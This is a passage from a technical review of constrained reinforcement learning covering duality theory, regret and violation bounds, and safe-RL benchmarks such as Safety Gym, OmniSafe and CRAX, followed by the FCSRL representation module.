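The standard multiplier rule is meant to minimise $g(\lambda)$, the highest value of $J_R - \lambda(J_C - d)$ that any policy can reach. For a policy within the threshold, this expression is at least the policy's reward, so $g$ is never below the best reward available within the threshold. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest value of $g$ and that best reward. If the gap is zero, the problem has strong duality, and minimising $g$ gives the best reward.

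For the delivery robot, with its threshold of 25, the fast route scores $20 - 15\lambda$ and the slow route scores $12 + 15\lambda$. Every mixture scores between the two, so $g$ is the larger of the two scores. It is smallest where the lines cross, at $\lambda = 0.267$, and equals 16 there. The half-and-half policy also has a reward of 16, so there is no gap. If the robot had to commit to one route, $g$ would stay the same but the best permitted reward would drop to 12, leaving a gap of 4 that no multiplier could close.

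*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and the agent may use any policy, including random ones. The result is not obvious, because total reward is not a concave function of the policy. The proof describes each policy by the discounted share of time it spends on each combination of state and action. Total reward and total cost are linear in these shares, and for any weighted average of two policies' shares, there is a policy with exactly those shares. The achievable pairs of reward and cost therefore form a convex set, like the line between the robot's two routes.

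The theorem also assumes Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy to satisfy the constraint with room to spare. The robot's slow route does so by a margin of 15. This margin limits how large the multiplier has to be. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, state the standard bound:

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{\text{reward of the best permitted policy} - \text{reward of the policy with room to spare}}{\text{margin}} .$$

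For the robot this is $(16 - 12)/15 = 0.267$, which happens to be the exact multiplier. If the designer lowered the threshold to 10, only the slow route would comply, with no margin. The duality gap would still be zero, but every multiplier above 0.267 would be optimal, with no upper limit. The standard update could never reduce the multiplier, because no policy costs less than 10. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) proves a more general result that matches this example. For problems scored on long-run average reward, strong duality holds without Slater's condition, which is needed only to bound the multiplier.

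### Why neural networks fall outside the result

A neural network cannot represent every policy. In continuous control, it typically outputs the mean of a bell-shaped distribution over actions, and sometimes the variance. At a fork, such a policy cannot steer left half the time and right half the time, because a bell curve centred between the two roads makes driving straight ahead the most likely action. *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) notes that strong duality does not hold in general when the policy is limited to a parameterised class.

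Paternain and colleagues show that the loss is small if the class is rich enough. Suppose that for any policy, the network can match the action probabilities in every state with a total error of at most $\varepsilon$. The lowest value of $g$ over the network's policies then falls short of the true optimum by at most

$$(B_R + \lambda B_C)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B_R$ and $B_C$ are the largest reward and cost per step, and $\lambda$ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly stricter threshold. If all three equal 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the shortfall is at most 2, when the largest possible total reward is 100. But Paternain and colleagues concede that most networks in use are not this flexible, for the reason the fork illustrates.

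Their convergence theorem also assumes that the learner finds a nearly optimal policy for every multiplier. Sampled gradient steps cannot guarantee this, because they are noisy and can stall at a local optimum. The theorem bounds the value of $g$ but not the cost of the current policy, so the policy can exceed the cost threshold even when the bound holds, as it does for the robot that always goes fast at $\lambda = 0.267$.

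Paternain and colleagues tested the theory on a small grid where the agent had to reach a goal by one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. When they computed the best policy for each multiplier exactly, the duality gap effectively vanished. With a single gradient step per multiplier update, which is closer to normal practice, the gap shrank more slowly. Merging neighbouring grid squares, so that the policy had to be the same in each, widened the gap, and with the coarsest merging the agent did not learn a successful policy. Strong duality gives good reason to think that adjusting a multiplier is sound in principle, but it doesn't show that a particular trained network will satisfy the safety constraint.

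### CPO's bound on a single update

CPO's theorem does not rely on strong duality. Achiam and colleagues prove that if an update solves CPO's constrained problem exactly, the cost of the new policy satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2} .$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the trust region, measured as the average KL divergence (a statistical distance) between the old and new policies. $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions, measured against the old policy.

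The bound allows some excess cost because CPO estimates cost as if the new policy would visit the same states as the old one, but a slightly different action now can change every later state. The error grows with the effective length of the episode, $1/(1-\gamma)$, and so does the sum of costs, which is why this factor is squared in the bound.

With the plausible values $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the permitted excess is

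$$\frac{0.141 \times 0.99 \times 0.1}{0.0001} \approx 140 .$$

If each step costs at most 1, however, the discounted cost of an episode cannot exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. Even an agent that did something unsafe on every step would satisfy the bound, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. Reducing the excess to 1 with the same $\varepsilon$ would require a trust region about 20,000 times smaller. The bound is more useful over short horizons. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the other values unchanged, the excess is about 1.3, compared with a maximum cost of 10.

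Achiam and colleagues also derived a stricter update that would keep every policy within the threshold. It adds a penalty to the predicted cost for moving away from the old policy. They did not use it because the penalty is so large for $\gamma$ near 1 that the steps might be very small. The practical version of CPO departs further from the theorem because of approximation and sampling errors, so the case for CPO on long tasks has to rest on experiments.

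### Regret, soft violation and hard violation

Another group of theorems covers the whole of learning. They compare the policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$ that an agent uses over $K$ episodes with the best permitted policy $\pi^*$. Regret is the total reward lost by not using $\pi^*$ from the start:

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(J_R(\pi^*) - J_R(\pi_k)\bigr).$$

There are two ways to add up violations. With $[x]_+$ meaning $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise,

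$$\text{Soft}(K) = \Bigl[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(J_C(\pi_k) - d\bigr)\Bigr]_+ , \qquad \text{Hard}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl[J_C(\pi_k) - d\bigr]_+ .$$

Soft violation lets a safe episode offset an unsafe one, while hard violation does not. Suppose the threshold is 25 and the policies' costs alternate between 15 and 35. After 1,000 episodes, the soft violation is zero because each excess of 10 cancels a shortfall of 10. The hard violation is $500 \times 10 = 5{,}000$.

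Regret can cancel across episodes in the same way. The robot that oscillates between its two routes under the standard multiplier rule alternately earns 20 and 12. Its average of 16 matches the best permitted policy, so its regret is zero, as is its soft violation. Some papers therefore also report "strong" regret, which counts only the episodes that earn less than $\pi^*$.

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, analysed methods that plan by linear programming and Lagrangian methods, which adjust a multiplier, and obtained stronger guarantees for linear programming. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that the bounds for the Lagrangian methods let episodes under the cost threshold offset episodes over it, while those for linear programming did not. In the simulations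 of *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), standard Lagrangian methods could accumulate strong regret, which doesn't allow this offsetting, in proportion to the number of episodes. Versions with a regularisation term, which damps the alternation between exceeding the threshold and staying under it, did not.

### The best known rates

Theorists usually aim for regret and violation that grow no faster than $\sqrt{K}$. The average per episode then shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$, so running four times as many episodes halves it. The strongest results cover tabular and linear problems. A tabular problem has a limited number of states $S$ and actions $A$, so the agent can keep separate statistics for each combination. In a linear problem, the designer supplies $n$ numerical features for each state and action, and rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear in these features.

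If small violations are acceptable, a cost threshold need not make a tabular problem harder to learn. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of both the best reward and the threshold in about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps per episode. This matches the lower bound for problems without constraints. Finding a final policy with no violation takes about $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ episodes, where $\zeta$ is the largest margin by which any policy can meet the threshold. With 100-step episodes and a margin of 10, that is 100 times as many episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The final policy is a random mixture of all the policies used in training, so it can meet the threshold even if some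 of those policies do not.

An agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot tell which actions are safe, so avoiding violations during learning requires prior knowledge. In *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) give their algorithm, DOPE+, a baseline policy and its expected cost, which is strictly below the threshold. DOPE+ counts how often each action leads to each next state and plans with optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost. If a plan's pessimistic cost estimate meets the threshold, its true expected cost does too, with high probability. Early on, the cost estimates may be so pessimistic that no plan qualifies, so methods of this kind begin with the baseline.

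Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) extended the zero-violation guarantee to linear problems in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*. Their algorithm runs the safe policy only while that policy's cost is still uncertain, and they prove that the number of such episodes grows only logarithmically. For $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, the best earlier method for linear problems allowed $\sqrt{K}$ violation and needed computation on the order of $K^H$, which is $10^{30}$ for 1,000 episodes of ten steps.

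A baseline that barely meets the threshold slows learning because it leaves the agent little room to explore. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) addresses this with MA-OPS, which first searches for a policy with a larger margin below the threshold, without exceeding the threshold, and then uses it as the baseline. If the original margin is 0.1, the largest possible margin is 5 and there are a million episodes, the regret bound falls from 10,000 to about 200, ignoring constants. Zuo and Stradi also prove a matching lower bound, so no safe algorithm can do much better in their setting, where rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes.

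The algorithm in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, 2026) works without a safe baseline or Slater's condition, even if rewards and costs change arbitrarily. It assumes that the agent sees the full reward and cost functions after each episode. It permits some violation, but bounds both regret and hard violation at $\sqrt{K}$. The best earlier bound for linear problems with changing rewards was $K^{3/4}$. Over a million episodes, $\sqrt{K}$ is 1,000 and $K^{3/4}$ is about 31,600.

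The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. $\xi$ is the known baseline's margin, and $\rho$ is the largest margin any policy can achieve. The rows for MA-OPS and for Yu, Wei and Lee show only the dependence on $K$ and the margins.

| Method | Problem | Regret | Hard violation | Safe starting knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP (Efroni and colleagues) | Tabular | $H^2\sqrt{S^2AK}$ | $H^2\sqrt{S^2AK}$ | None |
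| DOPE+ | Tabular | $H^{2.5}\sqrt{S^2AK}/\xi$ | 0 | Safe policy and its expected cost |
| MA-OPS | Tabular, changing rewards | $\sqrt{K}/\rho + 1/(\xi\rho)$ | 0 | Safe policy and an upper limit on its expected cost |
| Kitamura and colleagues | Linear | $\sqrt{n^5H^8K}/\xi$ | 0 | Safe policy and its margin |
| Yu, Wei and Lee | Linear, changing rewards and costs | $\sqrt{K}$ | $\sqrt{K}$ | None |

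*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) bounds both regret and hard violation at order $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes without Slater's condition, if costs come from a fixed distribution. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) keeps hard violation almost constant as training continues, but allows strong regret to grow as $K^{5/6}$, which is 100,000 for a million episodes.

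These rates describe growth over very long training and can be uninformative before that. For a tiny tabular problem with ten states, four actions and ten steps per episode, OptCMDP's bound on hard violation is $2{,}000\sqrt{K}$. If each step costs at most 1, total cost cannot exceed $10K$, so the bound is uninformative for the first 40,000 episodes. For a linear problem with ten features, 100 steps and a margin of 10, the regret bound of Kitamura and colleagues is uninformative for about the first $10^{15}$ episodes. The algorithms may do far better than their bounds, but the bounds can't justify trusting them on a robot. The linear results also require features known in advance, and the rates known so far are worse when the agent has to learn the features.

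### What the bounds leave open about a single episode

A bound on cumulative violation does not restrict how the violation is distributed across episodes. If hard violation over 10,000 episodes is at most 100, the agent may have exceeded the threshold by 0.01 in every episode, or by 25 in four episodes and not at all in the rest. Zhou and colleagues state that their cumulative guarantees "do not imply per-episode safety during learning".

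Zero hard violation is a stronger guarantee because it requires every policy $\pi_k$ to meet the threshold. But the threshold applies to $J_C(\pi_k)$, the policy's expected cost, and a single episode can exceed it. A robot can therefore have zero hard violation even if half its trips exceed the threshold.

Some algorithms with a zero-violation guarantee work this way. At the start of each episode, S-OPS, the method that MA-OPS builds on, randomly picks either the safe baseline or a new policy and follows it until the episode ends. Suppose the threshold is 25, the baseline has an expected cost of 10, and the pessimistic estimate for the new policy is 40. S-OPS then picks each with probability one half, so the expected cost is at most 25. If the pessimistic estimate is accurate, episodes that use the new policy have an average cost of 40.

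If costs are never negative, an expected cost of 25 means that at most a quarter of episodes can cost 100 or more. A designer who cannot accept that many high-cost episodes needs a different constraint, such as a limit on the worst few per cent of episodes or on each episode.

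## Benchmark comparisons of the base algorithms

The theorems do not show which base algorithm works best with neural networks, so researchers train the algorithms on the same simulated tasks and compare their reward and cost. No algorithm does best on every benchmark. An algorithm that does well on one benchmark can exceed the cost threshold on most tasks in another, and small changes to the threshold or the training settings can alter the ranking.

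### Safety Gym and the 2019 results

Most comparisons use tasks derived from Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released in 2019. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* describes the current form of its Goal task. A small robot called Point has to reach a target in a flat arena. Each time it does, a new target appears at a random location, until the episode ends at 1,000 steps. The robot can turn and drive forwards or backwards, and it senses its own motion and nearby objects. It earns a reward for getting closer to the target and a bonus for reaching it. The arena contains circular hazards, and each step inside one adds a cost of 1. The usual threshold is an average cost of 25 per episode.

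In two other tasks, the robot must push a box to a target or press the correct button. Ray and colleagues tested PPO and TRPO, their Lagrangian versions, and CPO. The unconstrained learners earned the most reward but had the highest costs. The Lagrangian methods brought cost close to the threshold but gave up much of the reward. CPO kept more of the reward but usually stayed above the threshold, despite its theorem limiting constraint violations at each update. This finding is somewhat more credible because Achiam, who led the work on CPO, also worked on this benchmark. According to Neurohive's *OpenAI Releases Safety Gym for Reinforcement Learning*, existing algorithms had little trouble with the easiest environments but failed on the hardest.

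Safety-Gymnasium (2023) succeeded Safety Gym and added tasks in which a robot must run under a speed limit. OmniSafe publishes results for its algorithms on 14 of these tasks, after 10 million training steps and with a cost threshold of 25. On the eight navigation tasks, the average cost was 40.1 for CPO, 32.6 for PPO-Lagrangian and 28.7 for TRPO-Lagrangian. This order matches the 2019 results, but PPO-Lagrangian finished under the threshold on only three of the eight tasks and TRPO-Lagrangian on only two. CPO met the threshold on all six speed-limit tasks, while each Lagrangian method exceeded it on one.

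### How benchmarks score reward and cost

Episodic return, $R$, is the undiscounted sum of rewards in an episode, and episodic cost, $C$, is the undiscounted sum of costs. Benchmarks usually average both over many episodes of the trained policy.

Neither score measures how much harm the agent did while learning. Ray and colleagues measured this with the cost rate, the total cost during training divided by the number of steps taken. Suppose an agent averages a cost of 100 per 1,000-step episode in the first half of training and 20 in the second half. Its final cost is below the threshold of 25, but its cost rate is 0.06, more than twice the 0.025 that the threshold implies.

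Rewards on different tasks have different scales, so some comparisons normalise them:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{PPO}} - R_{\text{random}}}, \qquad C_{\text{norm}} = \frac{C}{d}.$$

Normalised reward is 0 for a random policy and 1 for unconstrained PPO. A normalised cost above 1 means the agent exceeded the threshold. On the easier Goal task, OmniSafe reports a reward of 20.46 and a cost of 28.84 for CPO, and a reward of 25.44 for PPO. If a random policy earned a reward of 0, CPO would have a normalised reward of 0.80 and a normalised cost of 1.15.

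### The two-step ranking

Comparisons need to account for both reward and cost, because an agent can earn a high reward by acting recklessly or keep its cost low by standing still. A common approach is to exclude every method whose average cost exceeds the threshold and rank the rest by reward. Ray and colleagues used a stricter version in which, among agents that meet the threshold, one beats another only if it is better on reward or cost rate and no worse on the other.

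The table applies the simpler rule to some of OmniSafe's results on the easier Goal task.

| Method | Reward | Cost | Rank by reward | Two-step rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 25.44 | 55.72 | 1 | Set aside |
| CPO | 20.46 | 28.84 | 2 | Set aside |
| TRPO with PID control | 19.24 | 21.38 | 3 | 1 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.51 | 22.98 | 4 | 2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12.96 | 25.80 | 5 | Set aside |
| PPO with SautéRL | 7.06 | 20.04 | 6 | 3 |

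Under this rule, TRPO with PID control moves from third place to first. The rule makes sense because a designer who takes the threshold seriously cannot use a policy that exceeds it, but it treats a cost of 25.8 the same as a cost of 250. SautéRL ranks above PPO-Lagrangian despite earning about half the reward, because PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was 0.8 over the threshold. That cost had a standard deviation of 35, so another set of runs could easily have reversed the order.

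Some methods meet the cost threshold almost by construction. OmniSafe includes a version of PPO that ends an episode as soon as its cost reaches 25. On five of the eight navigation tasks, its cost is exactly 25.00 with no variation, which satisfies a limit of "at most 25" but not "below 25". It also earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on all eight tasks. Ending the episode early may be a good solution where stopping is always safe, which it isn't for a car on a motorway.

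*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) evaluates its own method, SafeDSR, with a single new metric called the safe goal rate. This is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches its goal and keeps that episode's cost within the budget. The paper argues that this metric avoids having to weigh reward against cost. Safe goal rates also stay comparable when the environment changes and the safe route becomes longer.

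The two approaches can rank the delivery robot's policies differently. The two-step ranking places the half-and-half policy above the slow route because it earns more and its average cost is exactly at the threshold. If every trip reaches its destination, the safe goal rate is 100% for the slow route and 50% for the half-and-half policy, so the order is reversed. The safe goal rate is therefore a stricter test of compliance, but it ignores any reward beyond reaching the goal and counts an episode with a cost of 26 the same as one with a cost of 400.

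### CRAX: eight tasks at three levels

The largest recent comparison is in *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs both simulation and training on a graphics processor. It has eight tasks, each with three levels of difficulty.

| Task | Aim | What incurs cost | Change from level 1 to level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | Reach a series of targets | Hazards | 12 hazards become 20, some of them solid |
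| Point Push | Push a block to a target | Hazards | The target starts to move |
| Point Circle | Circle at a set radius | Leaving the arena, hazards | The arena shrinks and gains two hazards |
| Humanoid Velocity | Run forward | Exceeding a speed limit | The limit halves |
| Humanoid Height | Move under a low ceiling | Rising too high | The limit falls from 1.3 to 1.0 metres |
| Spider Lift | Walk on six legs | Putting restricted feet down | Two restricted feet become four |
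| Walker Pathway | Walk on two legs | Stepping in hazards | The largest gap between hazards shrinks from 6 to 2 metres |
| Reacher Reach | Touch a target with a jointed arm | Crossing hazards | Four hazards become ten |

CRAX peaked at about a million simulated steps per second on two tasks and 340,000 on a third, which was 25 to 180 times the peak speed of Safety-Gymnasium on the same hardware. The full evaluation took two weeks on a single processor, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate that it would have taken almost a year in Safety-Gymnasium.

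*CRAX* compares unconstrained PPO with seven safe methods. PPO-Cost subtracts a fixed penalty of 1 per unit of cost. FOCOPS calculates an ideal constrained policy at each update and trains the network to approach it. The other five are PPO-Lagrangian, PPO with PID control, PPO with SautéRL, P3O and CRPO. Each method trained for 500 million steps with ten seeds. The main text describes the scores as averages over 128 evaluation episodes of the final policy, but an appendix describes them as scores from training episodes.

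A method wins a task if it earns the most reward among the methods with a cost below 25. In the table, each task counts once at each level, for a total of 24. The last column recounts the wins from the published scores with a threshold of 25.5.

| Method | Wins | Share of tasks with cost below 25 | Wins at 25.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 5 |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 5 |
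| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% | 1 |
| PPO | 2 | 12% | 2 |
| PPO with PID control | 1 | 79% | 1 |
| PPO-Cost | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| PPO with SautéRL | 1 | 25% | 1 |

PPO-Lagrangian stays under the threshold most reliably, exceeding it only on the easiest Point Circle task, where its cost was 25.3. But it often gives up a lot of reward. On the second level of Point Goal, its reward was 16.7 at a cost of 7.3, compared with 73.3 at a cost of 24.6 for FOCOPS and 64.1 at a cost of 23.4 for P3O. Tomilin and colleagues judge P3O and FOCOPS the strongest overall.

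Raising the threshold by 2% gives CRPO five wins instead of three, tying it with FOCOPS. At the original threshold, for example, CRPO loses the hardest Reacher Reach task despite a reward of 140.0, because its cost of 25.0 is too high. FOCOPS wins that task with a reward of 125.4 at a cost of 24.2. P3O has the most wins at either threshold.

A low cost can also mean that an agent has learned very little. FOCOPS complied on every Walker Pathway level, but on the first level its reward was 877, compared with 9,137 for P3O. On the hardest Spider Lift task, P3O won with a reward of 0.1 because no compliant method had learned to walk. PPO's two wins both came on tasks where it stayed under the threshold even though it does not constrain cost, so the constraint had no effect on the result.

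PPO's scores are also a reason to doubt normalised reward, which uses PPO to measure what an agent can earn without a constraint. On the second level of Point Goal, PPO earned only 30.0, so FOCOPS would have a normalised reward of 2.4 if a random policy earned 0. A constraint cannot raise the best reward available, so PPO must have been far from the best unconstrained policy.

Final scores hide large differences during training. Tomilin and colleagues measured these for four methods on the easiest level with

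$$\text{cumulative violation} = \frac{\text{average of } \max(C - d,\, 0) \text{ over training}}{d} .$$

Like hard violation, this score does not let costs below the threshold offset costs above it. P3O learned faster than PPO-Lagrangian and PID control on five of the eight tasks, but it had the highest cumulative violation on every task except Point Circle. On Humanoid Velocity, its average excess was larger than the threshold itself, even though its final cost was below the threshold. PID control had less cumulative violation than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either exceeded the threshold. P3O's eight wins are a poor reason to choose it if harm during training matters, as it would on a physical robot.

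Tomilin and colleagues also tested the off-policy method SAC-Lagrangian on four tasks. It kept cost within the threshold on all four and reached a reward of 4,988 on Humanoid Height, compared with 2,719 for PPO-Lagrangian. Its cost settled at 5.4 on Point Goal and 0.4 on a speed-limit task, while PPO-Lagrangian used most of the allowed cost on both and got higher rewards.

Learning from camera images was much harder than learning from ordinary sensor readings. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a useful policy from images, even at the easiest level and without a constraint. On the other three, the safe methods earned less reward and met the cost threshold less reliably than they did with sensor readings.

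### Why benchmarks disagree about the order

The table compares the six methods that appear in both OmniSafe's results and CRAX, using the easiest Goal task in each. The reward scales differ, so only the ranking within each benchmark is meaningful.

| Method | OmniSafe reward | OmniSafe cost | CRAX reward | CRAX cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 25.44 | 55.72 | 36.6 | 100.4 |
| FOCOPS | 14.97 | 33.72 | 37.2 | 25.1 |
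| PPO-Lagrangian | 12.96 | 25.80 | 34.3 | 24.9 |
| PPO with PID control | 8.43 | 25.74 | 34.0 | 24.9 |
| PPO with SautéRL | 7.06 | 20.04 | 33.9 | 94.0 |
| P3O | 1.6 | 31.1 | 33.6 | 25.2 |

In OmniSafe's results, SautéRL is the only one of the six algorithms with a cost below the threshold. In CRAX, SautéRL's cost is almost four times the threshold, and PPO-Lagrangian ranks first.

Differences in the tasks and training are part of the explanation. CRAX's arena has more goals and denser hazards, and its agents train for 50 times as many steps. The physics simulators are a less likely cause. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on closely matched versions of a speed-limit task in CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium, and it reached a reward of about 3,000 with a cost near 25 in both.

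Results also depend on the algorithm's settings. On Point Goal, the SautéRL agent went from ignoring the constraint to giving up on the task when Tomilin and colleagues raised the discount factor on the remaining budget from 0.99 to 0.999. The cost fell from 93.6 to 0.2 and the reward from 34.6 to −0.6.

CRAX and OmniSafe use different versions of P3O. The CRAX version raises the penalty coefficient by 10% when the agent violates the threshold and lowers it by 10% otherwise, instead of keeping it fixed. This makes it behave more like a Lagrangian method and may help explain why P3O wins the most tasks in CRAX but fails every navigation task in OmniSafe's results.

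CPO's relative performance also depends on the task. Xu, Yang and colleagues (*OmniPiano*, 2026) trained simulated robot hands to play piano pieces while limiting joint movement or motor power. They compared CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, CRPO and CUP, which improves reward first and then corrects the policy for cost. On the tasks with joint limits, CPO and CRPO reduced cost without losing reward or note accuracy compared with unconstrained PPO. On the tasks with power limits, all four safe methods reduced cost but played less well. CPO was therefore among the better methods on joint limits, despite its poor record in navigation. The study used only three seeds per method and reported results as training curves, so it does not support a precise ranking.

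### One threshold for every task

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* uses cost thresholds of 5 for three running robots, 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button in its main experiments. A further experiment tests a threshold of 20 on every task. The table gives the returns for PPO-Lagrangian, the only standard base algorithm in the study.

| Task | Task-specific threshold | Return | Return with a threshold of 20 |
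|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 |
| Walker2d (running) | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 |
| Humanoid (running) | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 |
| Goal | 20 | 23.50 | 23.50 |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 |

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* describes the returns on Push and Button under the tighter threshold as near zero. That is a little strong for PPO-Lagrangian, which kept 38% of its looser-threshold return on Push and 29% on Button. But the differences between methods had largely disappeared. On Push, three of the four methods finished between 1.77 and 1.90, compared with 3.20 to 4.77 for the same three under the looser threshold. On the running tasks, quadrupling the threshold raised returns by at most 7%.

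The same cost threshold is stricter for some tasks than for others. At 20 unsafe steps, the running robots give up little reward to comply, while the Push and Button robots lose most of theirs. Setting a separate threshold for each task solves this problem but gives researchers more freedom to pick values that suit their own method. Results at several thresholds would show whether the algorithms keep the same ranking.

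Tomilin and colleagues tested PPO-Lagrangian with cost thresholds of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the threshold from 25 to 15 reduced reward by more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. Optimal policies should follow the same pattern, because the convexity behind strong duality means that each extra unit of permitted cost adds no more reward than the one before.

Loosening the cost threshold does not always improve a trained policy's performance. Xu and colleagues varied the threshold from 4.32 to 144 on a four-handed piano task with a power limit. Policies trained with CPO played better under the two looser thresholds than under the two stricter ones, but CUP had its lowest note accuracy under the loosest threshold. Every policy allowed at 43.2 is also allowed at 144, so CUP's low accuracy there must come from the training process or chance. Neither method met the strictest threshold within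 5 million steps.

### Seeds, tuning and simplified costs

Many published rankings are based on too few training runs. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method 20 times on their easiest level and calculated how uncertain the scores would be with fewer runs. On average, the 95% confidence interval extended 90% either side of the mean with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. Small samples can also understate the uncertainty. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to give similar scores.

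Ten seeds are still too few to separate close results on the hardest tasks. On Walker Pathway, the interval with ten seeds extends about 30% either side of the mean. P3O had the best result on the first level, 9,137, followed by SautéRL with 9,095 and PPO-Lagrangian with 8,974, a spread of less than 2%.

Tuning can change the ranking of algorithms even when there are enough seeds. FOCOPS won the easiest Point Push task in the main CRAX results. Tomilin and colleagues then found that lowering PPO's clipping limit from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 25.3 to 81.2, with a cost of 24.9. FOCOPS, which has no such limit, earned between 29 and 54 in the same tuning tests. Much of its original advantage therefore came from a poor default setting for its competitors. In these tests, general learning settings affected reward far more than safety-specific settings.

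Unequal tuning is a particular problem when researchers compare a new method with standard ones. Girstl and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned their own method but left OmniSafe's algorithms at their default settings, so those algorithms might have done better with equal tuning.

The costs in these benchmarks are also unrealistic, and more seeds and fairer tuning would not change that. In Safety Gym's Goal task, a step at the edge of a hazard costs as much as a step through its centre. Some CRAX tasks assign a higher cost the further a robot enters a hazard, but the designers still choose how quickly the cost rises. Xu and colleagues limit the power sent to an "injured" thumb, but they chose the limit for the benchmark and did not base it on medical evidence. A cost of 24 in such a task shows that an algorithm can meet a numerical limit, but not how much harm that cost would represent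 on a real robot, because none of these benchmarks tests how well its cost function measures harm.

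## Paired experiments: a feasibility-predicting encoder added to PPO and TD3

FCSRL (feasibility consistent safe reinforcement learning), published in 2024, is a representation module that trains an encoder to predict whether, and how soon, the agent will next do something unsafe. The paper introducing it tests PPO-Lagrangian and TD3-Lagrangian with and without the module. These paired runs can show whether the module improves a base algorithm, which benchmark rankings cannot do because they compare whole base algorithms.

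### Why sparse costs make a noisy critic

The cost is 0 on most steps of a task like Safety Gym's Goal, so a cost critic trains mainly on zeros, with a few runs of ones from when the robot drove through a hazard. Nearly identical states can also lead to very different costs. A robot that just misses a hazard incurs no cost, while one a few centimetres to the side may spend 20 steps inside it. The critic has to learn these abrupt changes from few examples.

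Cen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility Consistent Representation Learning for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the resulting errors reduce reward whether the critic overestimates or underestimates cost. If its estimates are too high, the agent avoids harmless areas. If they are too low, the agent exceeds the threshold, and the Lagrange multiplier rises until the penalty restricts the agent. Gao and colleagues, who designed MICE, found consistent underestimation.

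In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) showed the problem in simulated highway driving. Their agent learned from a fixed set of recorded episodes, in which the only cost label marked the step where a monitor stopped the car. The critic assigned almost all the cost to that final position and nearly none to other positions, even those where the car was already dangerously close to another vehicle.

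They addressed this by changing the cost labels. They trained a second network to predict an episode's total cost from the steps so far, updated the prediction every few steps, and assigned cost to the steps where it rose. Each episode's total stayed the same, so the best policy did too, but the critic's estimates now increased gradually as the car approached traffic. Violations fell roughly fivefold across the driving task and a robot-arm task. FCSRL keeps the original cost labels and gives the critic a more informative input.

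### The encoder and its transition model

The encoder $g$ turns a state $s_t$ into a vector $z_t$ of 64 numbers, or 128 if the input is an image. A transition model takes $z_t$ and the action $a_t$ and predicts the next vector. Each prediction is fed back into the model to forecast further ahead, up to four steps in the main experiments. Training pushes these predictions towards the encodings of the states that actually followed.

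This objective has a trivial solution in which the encoder maps every state to the same vector. That makes every prediction perfect but leaves the encoding useless. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes this collapse as a known failure of models that predict their own encodings, particularly when no other objective, such as predicting reward, ties the encodings to the task.

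FCSRL guards against collapse with a target encoder $\bar g$, a second copy of the encoder that supplies the vectors to be matched. Gradient updates do not change the target encoder directly. Instead, its weights move 5% of the way towards the main encoder's weights at each update. Leaving out two small networks that process the vectors before the comparison, the dynamics loss is

$$\ell_{\text{dyn}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{4} \cos\bigl(\hat z_{t+k},\; \bar g(s_{t+k})\bigr),$$

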